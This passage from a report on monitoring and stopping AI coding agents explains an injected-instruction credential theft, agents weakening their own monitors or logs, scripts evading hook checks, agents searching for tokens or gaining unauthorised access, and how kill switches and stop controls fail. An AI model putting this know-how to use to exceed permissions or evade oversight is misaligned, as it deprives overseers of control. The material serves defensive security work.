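### A stolen credential at each point

Suppose a developer on a Windows laptop asks a coding agent how to use a software library. The agent fetches a documentation page that contains a hidden instruction. It follows the instruction, prints the project's `.env` file, which holds a cloud token, and uses curl to send the contents to an attacker's site.

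| Observation point | Record of the file read | Record of the upload | Chance to prevent the upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | The hidden instruction, the command that names `.env`, and the file's contents | The curl command and the address | Good, if the software recognises the instruction or a rule forbids the command |
| EDR | The command, and the read itself if the software collects such events | The curl process, the program that started it, and the destination | Only if a rule treats the behaviour as suspicious |
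| Network inspection | The web page and the file's contents, in traffic to the model | The destination, and the contents if the software also inspects ordinary web traffic | Good, if the software recognises the instruction in time |
| Gateway | The same traffic to the model, if it takes this route | The model's request to run curl, but not the direct connection to the site | Good, if the gateway withholds that request |
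| Service logs | None | None, because the attacker runs the site | None, although the cloud provider's log may show later use of the token |

The best time to intervene is when the web page arrives, before the agent opens `.env`. Once the harness adds the file's contents to the conversation, it sends them to the model provider on the next turn. Blocking curl after that still keeps the token from the attacker, but the provider has already received a copy.

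A malfunctioning agent could produce nearly the same records, for example by uploading the file to a debugging site while trying to fix an error. The software would have no hidden instruction to detect, so it would need a rule about the file or the destination.

### CrowdStrike's argument for combining records

CrowdStrike argues that a company needs hooks, network inspection and endpoint records together. It says hooks miss the model's response and some of the agent's actions, while network tools cannot stop an action that takes place on the laptop. CrowdStrike sells Falcon Guardian, which combines all three. Its earlier article, *AIDR*, described the endpoint as the only place to observe and control agents in real time.

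CrowdStrike's claim is partly overstated. A hook that runs before a tool call receives the part of the model's response that leads to an action. A network tool can also prevent an action by withholding the model's reply, because the harness then has no tool call to carry out. CrowdStrike's argument is stronger in two harder cases.

When an agent's model runs on the laptop, no conversation with the model leaves the device, so a gateway or a network tool elsewhere has nothing to inspect. Software on the laptop could in principle read messages between the harness and the local model, but only if it monitors connections inside the computer. Hooks still work, because the harness still has to carry out each tool call. If the harness supports hooks, they and EDR would cover this case without network inspection. Defender, however, relies on network inspection to check OpenClaw. If OpenClaw used a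 local model that Defender could not monitor, ordinary EDR records might be all that remained.

The other case is a script that acts after the harness has approved a tool call. An agent might add a few lines to a project's test script and then ask to run the tests. The hook before that call receives a harmless-looking command such as `npm test`. The script then reads a token and uploads it without making another tool call. A hook could have caught this earlier only if the software had examined the edit and determined what the new lines would do. Inspecting model traffic would have the same weakness. EDR can record the script's processes and its connection, so combining its records with those from hooks or model traffic helps an analyst link the upload to the earlier edit.

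Combining the records does not guarantee that anything stops the script in time. EDR would have to flag a test program's upload as suspicious, and many test programs use the network legitimately. A sandbox that blocked access to the token or the site would stop the script without having to identify it as suspicious. CrowdStrike (2026) says that Guardian connects prompts and tool calls to later activity only for supported agents. Its announcements do not report how often the product detects or stops such attacks.

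### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

When an agent and its user share an account, Windows records the same account name for both. CrowdStrike warns that an agent's actions are often indistinguishable from legitimate user activity. For example, the account name alone cannot show whether the employee or the agent opened a payroll file, so the company could blame the wrong one.

Process ancestry can often show whether the agent or the user took an action. EDR records which program started each process, so an analyst can trace an upload by curl back through a shell to Claude Code. This works best when the agent starts programs directly. If it creates a scheduled task, Windows starts the program later, and the chain no longer leads to the agent. If it writes a script that the user runs the next day, the chain leads to the user's terminal. A code editor with a built-in agent can also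 make the two harder to tell apart, because the user's commands and the agent's may both descend from the editor.

Security software can more easily tell an agent's actions from the user's when the agent has its own identity. Microsoft (2025) announced an agent workspace for Windows that attributes everything done inside it to an identity distinct from the user's, and session containers also give an agent its own account. Online services don't recognize local Windows accounts, so an agent needs a separate identity for them too. JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced on 19 October 2026 that more agents could have their own identities in Entra, its identity service. A service that accepts such an identity can name the agent in its log.

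None of this helps unless the agent uses that identity. The PocketOS agent contacted Railway with Crane's token, so giving the agent its own account on the laptop would not have let Railway identify it without other evidence.

### Keeping monitors and logs out of the agent's reach

An agent with the user's permissions can alter whatever the user can alter, including records of its own work. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes Numbat, a monitoring tool that reconstructs an agent's activity partly from session records in `~/.claude/` and `~/.codex/`, both in the user's home directory. Unless something else protects these records, an agent could delete them by mistake while clearing disk space or to hide what it did.

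Hook settings need the same protection, since an agent that can edit them may be able to switch off its own monitoring. Defender keeps its hook settings in the machine-wide policy section of the Windows registry, which ordinary user accounts normally cannot change. Its tamper protection also guards the main setting against unauthorised changes. These barriers are weaker if a developer runs the agent with administrator rights.

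Running the monitor as a separate program helps but is not enough. Cisco's DefenseClaw inspects agents from its own process and keeps one audit log for all of them. However, its policy file is in the user's home directory. An agent that can write there may be able to loosen the policy without tampering with the monitor itself.

Parnes writes that agents have weakened their own monitors, and advises companies to keep records where agents cannot reach them. On a laptop, that means sending copies of the records to another system as events happen, using an account that can add entries but not delete them. The receiving system should also raise an alert if monitoring records stop arriving while the laptop's agent is still working.

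### The privacy cost

Inspecting prompts lets an employer see things that employees may never have meant to share. Someone might ask a coding assistant about a medical appointment or a dispute with a manager in the same conversation as their work. On CrowdStrike's product page, a customer's security chief praises Falcon Guardian by saying "The visibility was insane", but the employees being monitored might feel differently about that visibility.

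A company can reduce the intrusion by scanning prompts on the laptop and keeping their text only when the software raises an alert. But this discards context that investigators may need if someone discovers a problem months later. One compromise is to delete most prompts quickly, restrict who can read the rest, and keep service logs for longer. Service logs can still show what an employee was working on, but they usually contain much less of what the employee wrote.

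## What triggers isolation, and who decides

Records of an agent's behaviour prevent harm only if a person or a program acts on them. A trigger is the condition under which software or a person isolates an agent. Any trigger can cause a false isolation, which stops an agent that was behaving properly, or fail to stop an agent that is doing damage.

### Seven triggers and their typical errors

The simplest trigger is an attempt at a forbidden action. A company might, for instance, end the session of any agent that tries to switch off logging. Such a rule requires no judgement about the agent's reasons, but it can miss context that matters. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of git push, the command that uploads code. A push to a team's private repository is routine, but the same push to a public one is a leak. A rule based only on the command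 will either stop ordinary work or let the leak through.

A decoy, also called a canary, is a file or credential with no legitimate use. A security team might put a fake cloud token in a folder that no task requires and set an alert for any attempt to use it. The October 2026 key practices suggest using canaries to detect agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds, according to The Vanguard USA. At PocketOS, a decoy might have exposed the agent's search for a token, but only if the agent had tried the fake token before the real one. False alarms come mainly from programs that open everything, such as backup software or an agent searching a whole disk for a word. An attempt to log in with the fake token is much stronger evidence than opening the file that contains it, because a harmless search does not use what it finds. Decoys miss agents that never come across them, including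 those that misuse access they properly have.

Repeated denials can indicate that an agent is trying to exceed its permissions. In Claude Code's auto mode, software, rather than the user, approves or refuses the agent's actions. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the model and asks the user how to proceed, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If the agent is running from a script with no user present, the harness ends the process. A badly written sandbox policy can cause repeated denials too, for example when an agent tries several harmless ways to install a package from a site that someone forgot to allow. Counting denials also misses an agent whose first harmful attempt succeeds.

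An abnormal rate or volume of activity is a useful trigger for isolating agents stuck in a loop. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells agent controls, says that a rogue agent is more often caught in a loop, running up the bill for the model, than carrying out a grand cyberattack. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends watching for sudden spikes in calls and unusually large data transfers. But a legitimate job, such as converting ten thousand images, can look just as abnormal. A limit on volume would also have missed the PocketOS deletion, which took a single request.

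A classifier can trigger isolation in cases that nobody wrote a rule for. It is a model that estimates whether an action is harmful or outside the agent's task, and the agent is isolated when the resulting score crosses a set level. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a product from Trust3 AI that can shut an agent down automatically when its security score falls too low. Classifiers tend to miss harmful actions that resemble reasonable problem-solving. A stricter setting catches more of these actions but also stops more legitimate work.

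A monitor's failure can itself trigger isolation, since the agent may have disabled the monitor. The October practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, The Vanguard USA reports. On laptops, though, monitors often stop reporting for harmless reasons, such as a lost wireless connection. A faulty software update could stop every agent in a company at once, even if none had misbehaved. A short pause is therefore a better response to a brief gap in the records, while evidence of tampering justifies terminating the agent. This trigger also misses a monitor that keeps running but produces wrong results. Connor Tabarrok of the safety evaluation company Equistamp told IT Brew that monitors can be attacked through the logs they read.

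People report problems that no one thought to monitor, such as a strange email from an agent to a customer. They may blame an agent for a colleague's mistake, but the main weakness of human reports is delay. Parnes cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach of an Australian government system that OpenAI reported to Australia after 84 days.

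### How auto mode judges an action

Anthropic has published detailed error rates for auto mode, which in August 2026 became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The software refuses single actions and does not isolate the agent each time, but its errors show how hard the underlying judgement is. It works as follows:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, as well as edits inside the project folder.
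2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is a second language model.
3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If it still refuses, the harness tells the agent why, and the agent can look for a safer way to do the task.

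The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach the classifier directly. Anthropic later saw the risk of persuasion in tests of separate monitors that read a model's reasoning. These monitors would have missed an incident in which a model attacked real systems, because they accepted its reasoning that the systems were simulated. But without tool results, the classifier cannot check whether an agent that tries to cancel a particular job looked up the job's name or invented it.

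One case in Anthropic's internal log closely resembles PocketOS. An agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens without asking. Auto mode's rules forbid this, but they also let the agent read files with its ordinary file-reading tool unchecked. If an agent found a token that way, the classifier would probably not check it until it tried to use the token.

### Error rates in Anthropic's tests and an outside test

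The classifier makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless action and a false negative when it allows a harmful one. Anthropic's two articles report several tests, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test.

| Test | Published by | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | Anthropic | 0.4% | Not measured |
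| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Anthropic | Not measured | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | Not measured | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a user study | Anthropic | Not measured | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Anthropic | Not given | 7% |
| 253 actions in the stress test | BestHub | 19.8% | 81.0% |

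The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to malfunctions and rogue actions, because real agents attempted those 52 actions while trying to help. With so few cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history.

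The classifier's quick stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless calls and missed 6.6 per cent of real overreaching actions. Adding the slower stage cut false positives to 0.4 per cent but nearly tripled the miss rate.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier after seeing some of the successful attacks, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic says the attacks were deliberately difficult, so the results do not indicate the miss rate in normal use.

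Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex. This is weak evidence that the classifier stops attacks, because only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average even when Anthropic's latest models ran without permission checks. OpenAI has since released a newer version of its review mode.

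BestHub explains that the stress test produced far worse results because it placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The test used four maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches of code, and varied how precise the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. In 93 of the 253 cases, the action never reached the classifier. The published counts imply that these included 51 of the 115 harmful actions that auto mode missed, so a better classifier alone would not have caught them. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier still missed 70.3 per cent of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

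None of these figures is a general error rate for agent monitoring. Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned all the tests of it. In the stress test, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, and another Claude model labelled the agent's actions, with human checks. The range from 5.7 to 81 per cent suggests accuracy depends heavily on how closely a harmful action resembles what the user asked for. A company would learn more from testing a classifier on the company's own routine tasks, with a few added targets that closely resemble the intended ones, than from these figures.

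### Why most alarms may be false

Even a trigger with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides data for a rough estimate of how rare it is. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, each one attempt by a model at a test task. It found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

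Suppose a monitor had checked all these runs, detected 90 per cent of the bad ones and raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others.

| | Runs with an incident | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6 | 141,000 |
| Alarm | About 5 | 1,410 |
| No alarm | About 1 | 139,590 |

Only about one alarm in 260 would be genuine. A better detection rate would barely help, since there are only six runs to find. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one run in 100 to about one in 26,000.

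Auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent looks better, but it applies to each tool call, and one run can contain hundreds. If the errors were independent, about a third of harmless runs with 100 calls would include at least one false block. This is tolerable in auto mode because the agent usually tries something else, but it would be much less so if every block isolated the agent.

A second check can reduce the false alarms that reach people. After its first review, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This worked for searching past records, but a live trigger has to finish both checks before the agent's next action.

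Evaluation runs are only a stand-in for office use. In these tests, Anthropic told the models to break into a target, ran them without the usual cybersecurity safeguards and, because of a configuration error, left them connected to the internet. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the agent to carry out a cyberattack. But office agents handle real email and files, where outsiders can plant instructions. The review also looked for only one serious kind of failure, so a count that included every wrongly deleted file would be higher.

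Surveys give higher numbers partly because they count organisations instead of runs. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53 per cent of organisations said agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells agent security, commissioned the survey. The two results are compatible, because at a rate of one bad run in 23,500, a company with 100,000 runs a year would expect about four bad runs and would almost certainly have at least one.

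### When isolation is worth its cost

A false alarm matters less if acting on it is cheap. Let p be the probability that the agent is misbehaving, L the loss that isolation would avoid if it is, and C the cost of a false isolation. Isolating the agent saves L with probability p, and wastes C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

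p > C / (C + L)

Suppose isolating a malfunctioning or rogue agent would avoid a loss of $20,000. If stopping one agent by mistake costs $100 of an employee's time, stopping it is worthwhile when the probability of a real problem is above 100 / 20,100, or about 0.5 per cent. If disconnecting the whole laptop by mistake costs $2,000, the threshold is 2,000 / 22,000, or about 9.1 per cent. A security team can therefore justify stopping a single agent on much weaker evidence than it needs to disconnect the laptop.

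An alarm from the monitor in the earlier example would not meet even the lower threshold, because only one alarm in 260 is genuine, a probability of about 0.4 per cent. Acting on every alarm would waste $141,000 on false isolations, at $100 each, to avoid losses of about $108,000. If the false-alarm rate were 0.4 per cent per run, the probability would rise to about 0.9 per cent, which is high enough to justify stopping the agent but far too low to justify disconnecting the laptop.

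Combining triggers can raise the probability much further. If a second alarm had the same error rates as the first and was fully independent of it, the probability when both went off would be about 26 per cent. Real triggers are seldom that independent. A single unusual but legitimate task, such as moving a company's files to a new service, might set off both a volume alarm and a rule about uploads.

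A narrower action may also prevent less of the loss. If cutting the agent's network access would avoid $5,000 of the $20,000 loss, while host isolation would avoid all of it, the threshold for cutting network access rises from 0.5 to about 2 per cent. Host isolation becomes the better choice above about 11 per cent, where its extra benefit of $15,000 outweighs its extra cost of $1,900.

| Probability of misbehaviour | Best response in this example |
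|---|---|
| Below 2% | Keep watching |
| 2% to 11% | Cut the agent's network access |
| Above 11% | Isolate the laptop |

If the agent were deleting local files, neither network measure would help much, and the team would have to end the agent's processes instead.

The formula depends on accurate estimates of the chance of misbehaviour and the possible loss. A classifier's score of 0.8 may not mean an 80 per cent chance of misbehaviour, so a company has to check what share of past alarms with that score were genuine. The possible loss varies with what the agent can reach, so a session with access to a production database should have a lower threshold than one confined to a folder of drafts.

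### Human and automatic decisions

Companies mostly leave the decision to people or only record the event. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), 38 per cent said that an action outside an agent's scope requires human approval, 24 per cent that it must be logged, and 11 per cent that their organisation blocks it automatically. Token Security, which sells controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. The answers also describe policy, which may differ from what happens during an incident.

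CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator decides when to trigger its AI Kill Switch, and the product logs each action. At launch it could stop agents at the gateway, and CrowdStrike promised the ability to stop them on the endpoint "soon". Having a person decide reduces the risk that one faulty rule will shut down useful agents, and makes clear who is accountable. But an agent can keep working until the administrator sees the alert, understands it and responds.

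Requiring approval for an action is safer in this respect, because the action waits and a slow reviewer delays the user without letting the damage continue. But the reviewer may approve it without looking closely. In the user study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, and less often as sessions grew longer, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

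That comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of human decisions. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and the study did not measure how often either side would refuse harmless commands. The testers were also users answering a stream of routine prompts. A security analyst who receives one alert with the evidence attached may do considerably better.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users could choose their own mode, so differences between users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

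A tiered scheme lets software take small steps at once and leaves larger ones to people. Zentera's *AI Agent Containment vs. Endpoint Isolation* describes one from a company that sells such controls:

| Action | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End one session | Software, under conditions approved in advance | A broken rule or a tripwire such as a decoy |
| Quarantine the agent on one laptop | Software, under conditions approved in advance | Repeated violations or signs of compromise |
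| Block the agent across the company | A named administrator | Signs that the laptops share the cause |

Zentera argues that a company can set sensitive triggers because an agent isolated by mistake can be back at work in minutes. The threshold formula supports this up to a point, but as the earlier example showed, mistaken isolations that cost only $100 each can add up to more than the losses that isolation prevents. Another limitation is that Zentera's quarantine cuts off only network access.

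Keeping a person in charge of the company-wide block makes sense because a mistake there stops every employee's agent at once. An attacker could also exploit an automatic rule by planting text that leads agents to touch a decoy, which could shut down agents throughout the company without the attacker breaking into anything. If software has already stopped the sessions that set off the alarm, the administrator does not have to decide in seconds.

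Companies also need to decide who may order an agent's isolation. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the company's chief information officer has that authority when the agent is part of business software. On a work laptop, the user is often the first to notice a problem and should be able to stop the agent without permission. But the user is a poor choice to overrule a security alarm, because the agent may be using forbidden means to do what the user wants. Auto mode hands the decision back to the user after repeated refusals, so a company that wants its security team to decide at that point has to arrange it separately.

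### Knowing which agent to stop

Parnes objects that products such as CrowdStrike's address the easier half of the problem. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he compares a kill switch to a brake, which "doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks it is harder to identify the right agent in time and to prove afterwards what it did.

The objection is strong on a laptop, where a developer may have two agents working on the same project under one account name. Stopping the wrong agent would combine both kinds of error, because it would interrupt useful work while the damage continued. Some agents also start subagents to handle parts of a task. If a subagent carries out a harmful instruction from the agent that started it, stopping only the subagent would leave the source of the problem running.

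A company may not know that an agent exists, and an administrator can hardly select an unlisted agent for isolation. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 82 per cent of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68 per cent were highly confident that they could see their agents.

JetStream lists a company's agents and the kind of work each is meant to do. Phipps told IT Brew that if a flight-booking agent tries to order computers, the mismatch shows both the problem and which agent to isolate. A mismatch is harder to spot with a coding assistant, whose purpose covers almost anything a developer does. For those agents, the harness can attach a session number to each tool call and report that number to the security software along with the process the call starts. An administrator could then trace a suspicious upload to one session and stop that session,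 provided the software can still link the process that made the upload to the session.

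## Stopping a running agent and keeping it stopped

A stop order can take effect at several points, from the agent's next tool call to the model that drives it, but stopping at any one of them leaves something running. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate photos from a shop's project folder. The agent writes and starts a script that, because of an error, deletes originals too. Only some ways of stopping the agent would also stop the script before it deletes the remaining photos.

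### Refusing a call, suspending and ending

Refusing the agent's next tool call is the least disruptive option, but the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. If the harness already allowed a call that started a script to delete photos, refusing the next call won't stop that script.

Suspending a program keeps it open but gives it no more processor time until someone resumes it. On macOS and Linux, security software can do this with a signal that programs cannot ignore. On Windows, it can suspend the program's threads, which are its separate lines of work. If the software suspends only the harness, no new tool call can start, but any script the harness has already started keeps running because it is a separate process. Linux can freeze both at once if they belong to the same control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together. Even then, data that the script has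 already passed to the operating system can still reach the disk or the network, and an online service will finish any request it has received.

A suspended program keeps its memory, which may hold evidence that exists nowhere else, such as the latest part of the conversation, the tokens the agent was using, or a command it never saved to disk. Investigators can copy this memory while the program is frozen. When a program ends, the operating system reclaims its memory, and investigators have only what reached the disk or the logs. However, a suspended program also keeps its file locks, so other programs that need those files may hang, and its network connections may time out.

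Ending the harness stops the agent's loop but may leave its script running, because a process can outlive the program that started it. Security software has to end the harness and all its descendants. It should list them first, since tracing them is harder once the harness has ended. A script that keeps starting new processes can still create some that aren't on the list. Linux control groups and their Windows counterpart, job objects, avoid this problem because the operating system can end every process in the group together. The harness or sandbox has to create the group before the agent starts work.

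Even a group does not contain work that the agent handed to another program. For example, a scheduled task will run even if the agent is no longer running.

### When the stop itself does damage

Ending a program while it is writing to a file can leave the file half finished. Some programs replace a file by emptying it and then writing the new contents, so a stop between the two steps leaves an empty file. Other programs avoid this by writing a complete new copy before swapping it in, and databases keep a log from which they can finish or undo an interrupted change. A script the agent has just written may have neither safeguard.

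A stop can also fall between two actions that belong together. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of stop controls in agent software, gives the example of a payment that a business first authorises and then collects. If someone approves the authorisation but rejects the collection, the authorisation remains until someone cancels it.

Some damage appears only when an agent restarts. LangGraph, a library for building agents, saves an agent's progress so that it can resume after an interruption. Khan found that, on some machines, an agent that crashed while saving could repeat a finished step when it resumed, resending any message or payment the step had already sent. Several other developers reproduced the problem.

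The right way to stop a program depends on what it is doing. If a script is deleting photos, ending it immediately is worth the risk of damaging one file. If an alarm is ambiguous and nothing is visibly going wrong, suspending the agent is better, because it can usually resume from the same point after a false alarm. Software can also request that a program close, then force it to end a few seconds later. The delay gives the program time to finish writing a file, but it also gives a harmful script more time to do damage.

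### Keeping the agent stopped

An agent can start again soon after someone stops it. The user may reopen it, a code editor may restart its built-in agent, or a scheduled task may launch it. To prevent this, a company can block the agent's program by its location, its publisher's signature or a digital fingerprint of its contents. A rule based on location fails if someone copies the program elsewhere, and a rule based on a fingerprint fails when an update changes the program. Agents that run inside a general-purpose program such as Node.js are harder to block, because a rule against Node.js would also stop the developer's other tools. These rules don't stop a program that is already running.

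Cutting the agent's network access prevents it from sending data or commands elsewhere. The block has to cover programs that the agent starts, since a command such as curl makes its own connections. It should also close existing connections, because some firewalls apply a new rule only to connections opened afterward. Even with the network cut, the script would still delete the photos, and any cloud job would keep running.

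An administrator can stop agents on hundreds of laptops at once by having a gateway refuse them access to their models. This measure reaches the most machines, although it gives the least control over what is already running on them. Each harness then receives no new tool calls, but a script its agent has already started needs nothing more from the model and runs to the end. The measure also fails if the model runs on the laptop or the harness has a direct route to a provider.

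### Failed stops in six agent frameworks

Users often rely on the harness's own controls, such as a cancel button or an approval prompt. Khan tested these controls in six open-source frameworks, the libraries from which developers build harnesses. He did not test finished coding assistants such as Claude Code or Copilot CLI. A stop failed if the framework broke any of four rules:

1. While a person is deciding on an approval request, no action that needs approval takes effect.
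2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When the agent resumes after a pause, it does not repeat an action.
4. Nothing takes effect after the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout.

An action counted as taking effect once the tool could no longer take it back, such as when it handed over an email for delivery. Khan used small test programs without a language model, so the results depend only on the framework. All six frameworks broke at least one rule.

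| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | No result | Yes | Acts past the deadline, before reporting the timeout |

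The approval failures happen because frameworks run some actions in parallel. A model might request a refund and a message to the customer in the same turn. If only the refund needs approval, the framework pauses the refund and sends the message, which may tell the customer the money is on its way. If both need approval but the developer attached the pause to only one branch of the workflow, the other action goes ahead, and a rejection comes too late to stop it. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that ran in parallel with an approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 actions scheduled for later steps did.

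Cancellation usually failed when a tool was running on a worker thread, a separate line of work that lets the rest of the program continue. The framework stopped waiting for the thread and reported that it had cancelled the run, but the thread still finished its job. Most of the Python frameworks Khan checked could cancel tools written to hand control back regularly, but in JavaScript even those tools completed their action.

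Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and ran each on three tasks, 100 times per task. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause. The rate was 44 per cent for GPT-4o, 19 per cent for Llama 3.3, 9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for DeepSeek's model. The action went ahead every time a model issued the relevant calls together, which DeepSeek's model never did.

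These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because Khan chose tasks likely to trigger the failure and put the approval pause on one branch of the workflow and the risky action on another. A harness that attached the pause to the risky action would have held that action and let only the harmless lookups through. On a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, GPT-4o and Claude mostly requested consequential actions one at a time. GPT-4o combined two or more in nine of the 52 turns in which it requested any. In those turns, approving or rejecting one action would not have controlled the others.

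An attacker can make the failure more likely. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with seven for Claude and none for Gemini. In all of those runs, the refund went out while the framework was waiting for approval.

### SoundGate's repair

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that has to permit each action before a tool carries it out:

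1. A short piece of code around the tool sends SoundGate the run's ID, a label for the action, and a note of whether it needs approval.
2. SoundGate refuses the action if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if it has already permitted the same action once.
3. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a person decides. Otherwise it permits the action at once.
4. The tool acts only after it receives permission.

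A thread that survives cancellation can keep computing, but SoundGate blocks its request to act. If SoundGate is unavailable, the code around the tool blocks the action.

With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. It also blocked the failures Khan had found in each of the six frameworks. In 20 customer-service tasks, it permitted all 20 legitimate changes and typically added about a millisecond to each change, while a whole task took more than half a minute. When it saved every decision to disk for crash recovery, it handled about 12,000 requests a second from 128 simultaneous clients. Khan wrote both the software and the tests, and 20 tasks are too few to rule out occasional wrong refusals.

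SoundGate controls only the tools that developers connect to it, so any tool they forget to connect can run unchecked. Khan closed this gap on Linux by having the kernel block every network destination except SoundGate, but did not build an equivalent for Windows or macOS. Coding agents are also harder to control because they do much of their work through shell commands. If the developer connects the shell as a single tool, SoundGate checks once whether the photo script may start and does not check each deletion.

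### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian. According to the announcement, the tool ends the agent, prevents it from relaunching on a chosen device or group of devices, and cuts its access to the company network.

The launch version of CrowdStrike's kill switch worked only at the company's gateway, so it could not terminate an agent "where it runs", as promised. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that controls for endpoints, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers were still in development. In a blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) describes the product as quick control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment. An undated DQ Channels article calls endpoint termination "planned next", and CrowdStrike does not appear to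 have released it by early December 2026.

The difference matters for the photo script, which would keep running after the gateway blocked the agent's access to its model. CrowdStrike's (2026) objections to network-only tools also apply to a kill switch that works only at the gateway. Until endpoint termination is available, a security team can end the agent's processes with ordinary EDR tools if it can identify them.

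Other companies sell products that control individual agents. Straiker's can suspend one agent or revoke its access to particular tools and data, according to TechRadar.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a stop system called Control Room on 9 November 2026. It covers research jobs on OpenAI's own infrastructure and not agents on customers' laptops, but the design is relevant because it does not depend on the job stopping itself. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

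1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, the job obtains an ID from Control Room.
2. The job sends this ID with each request for model output.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a researcher or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is scattered and changes often, while requests to the models follow fewer and more uniform paths. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that model output stops within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. The delay occurs because the system caches recent permissions to handle the volume of requests, so a job can continue briefly on a permission that Control Room has already withdrawn. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

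If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule applied at launch to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

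CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a stopped job's own programs may keep running without model output. Like a company gateway, Control Room may therefore fail to stop a script that is already running. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results, so the 35-second limit is OpenAI's own figure.

A company would have trouble matching Control Room on employees' laptops, because OpenAI operates the engines that run its research models, while a developer can download a model or use a personal account with another provider. The company would also have to decide whether a gateway failure should halt all agents, as it does at OpenAI, or let them work without supervision.

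### How many calls an agent can make before it stops

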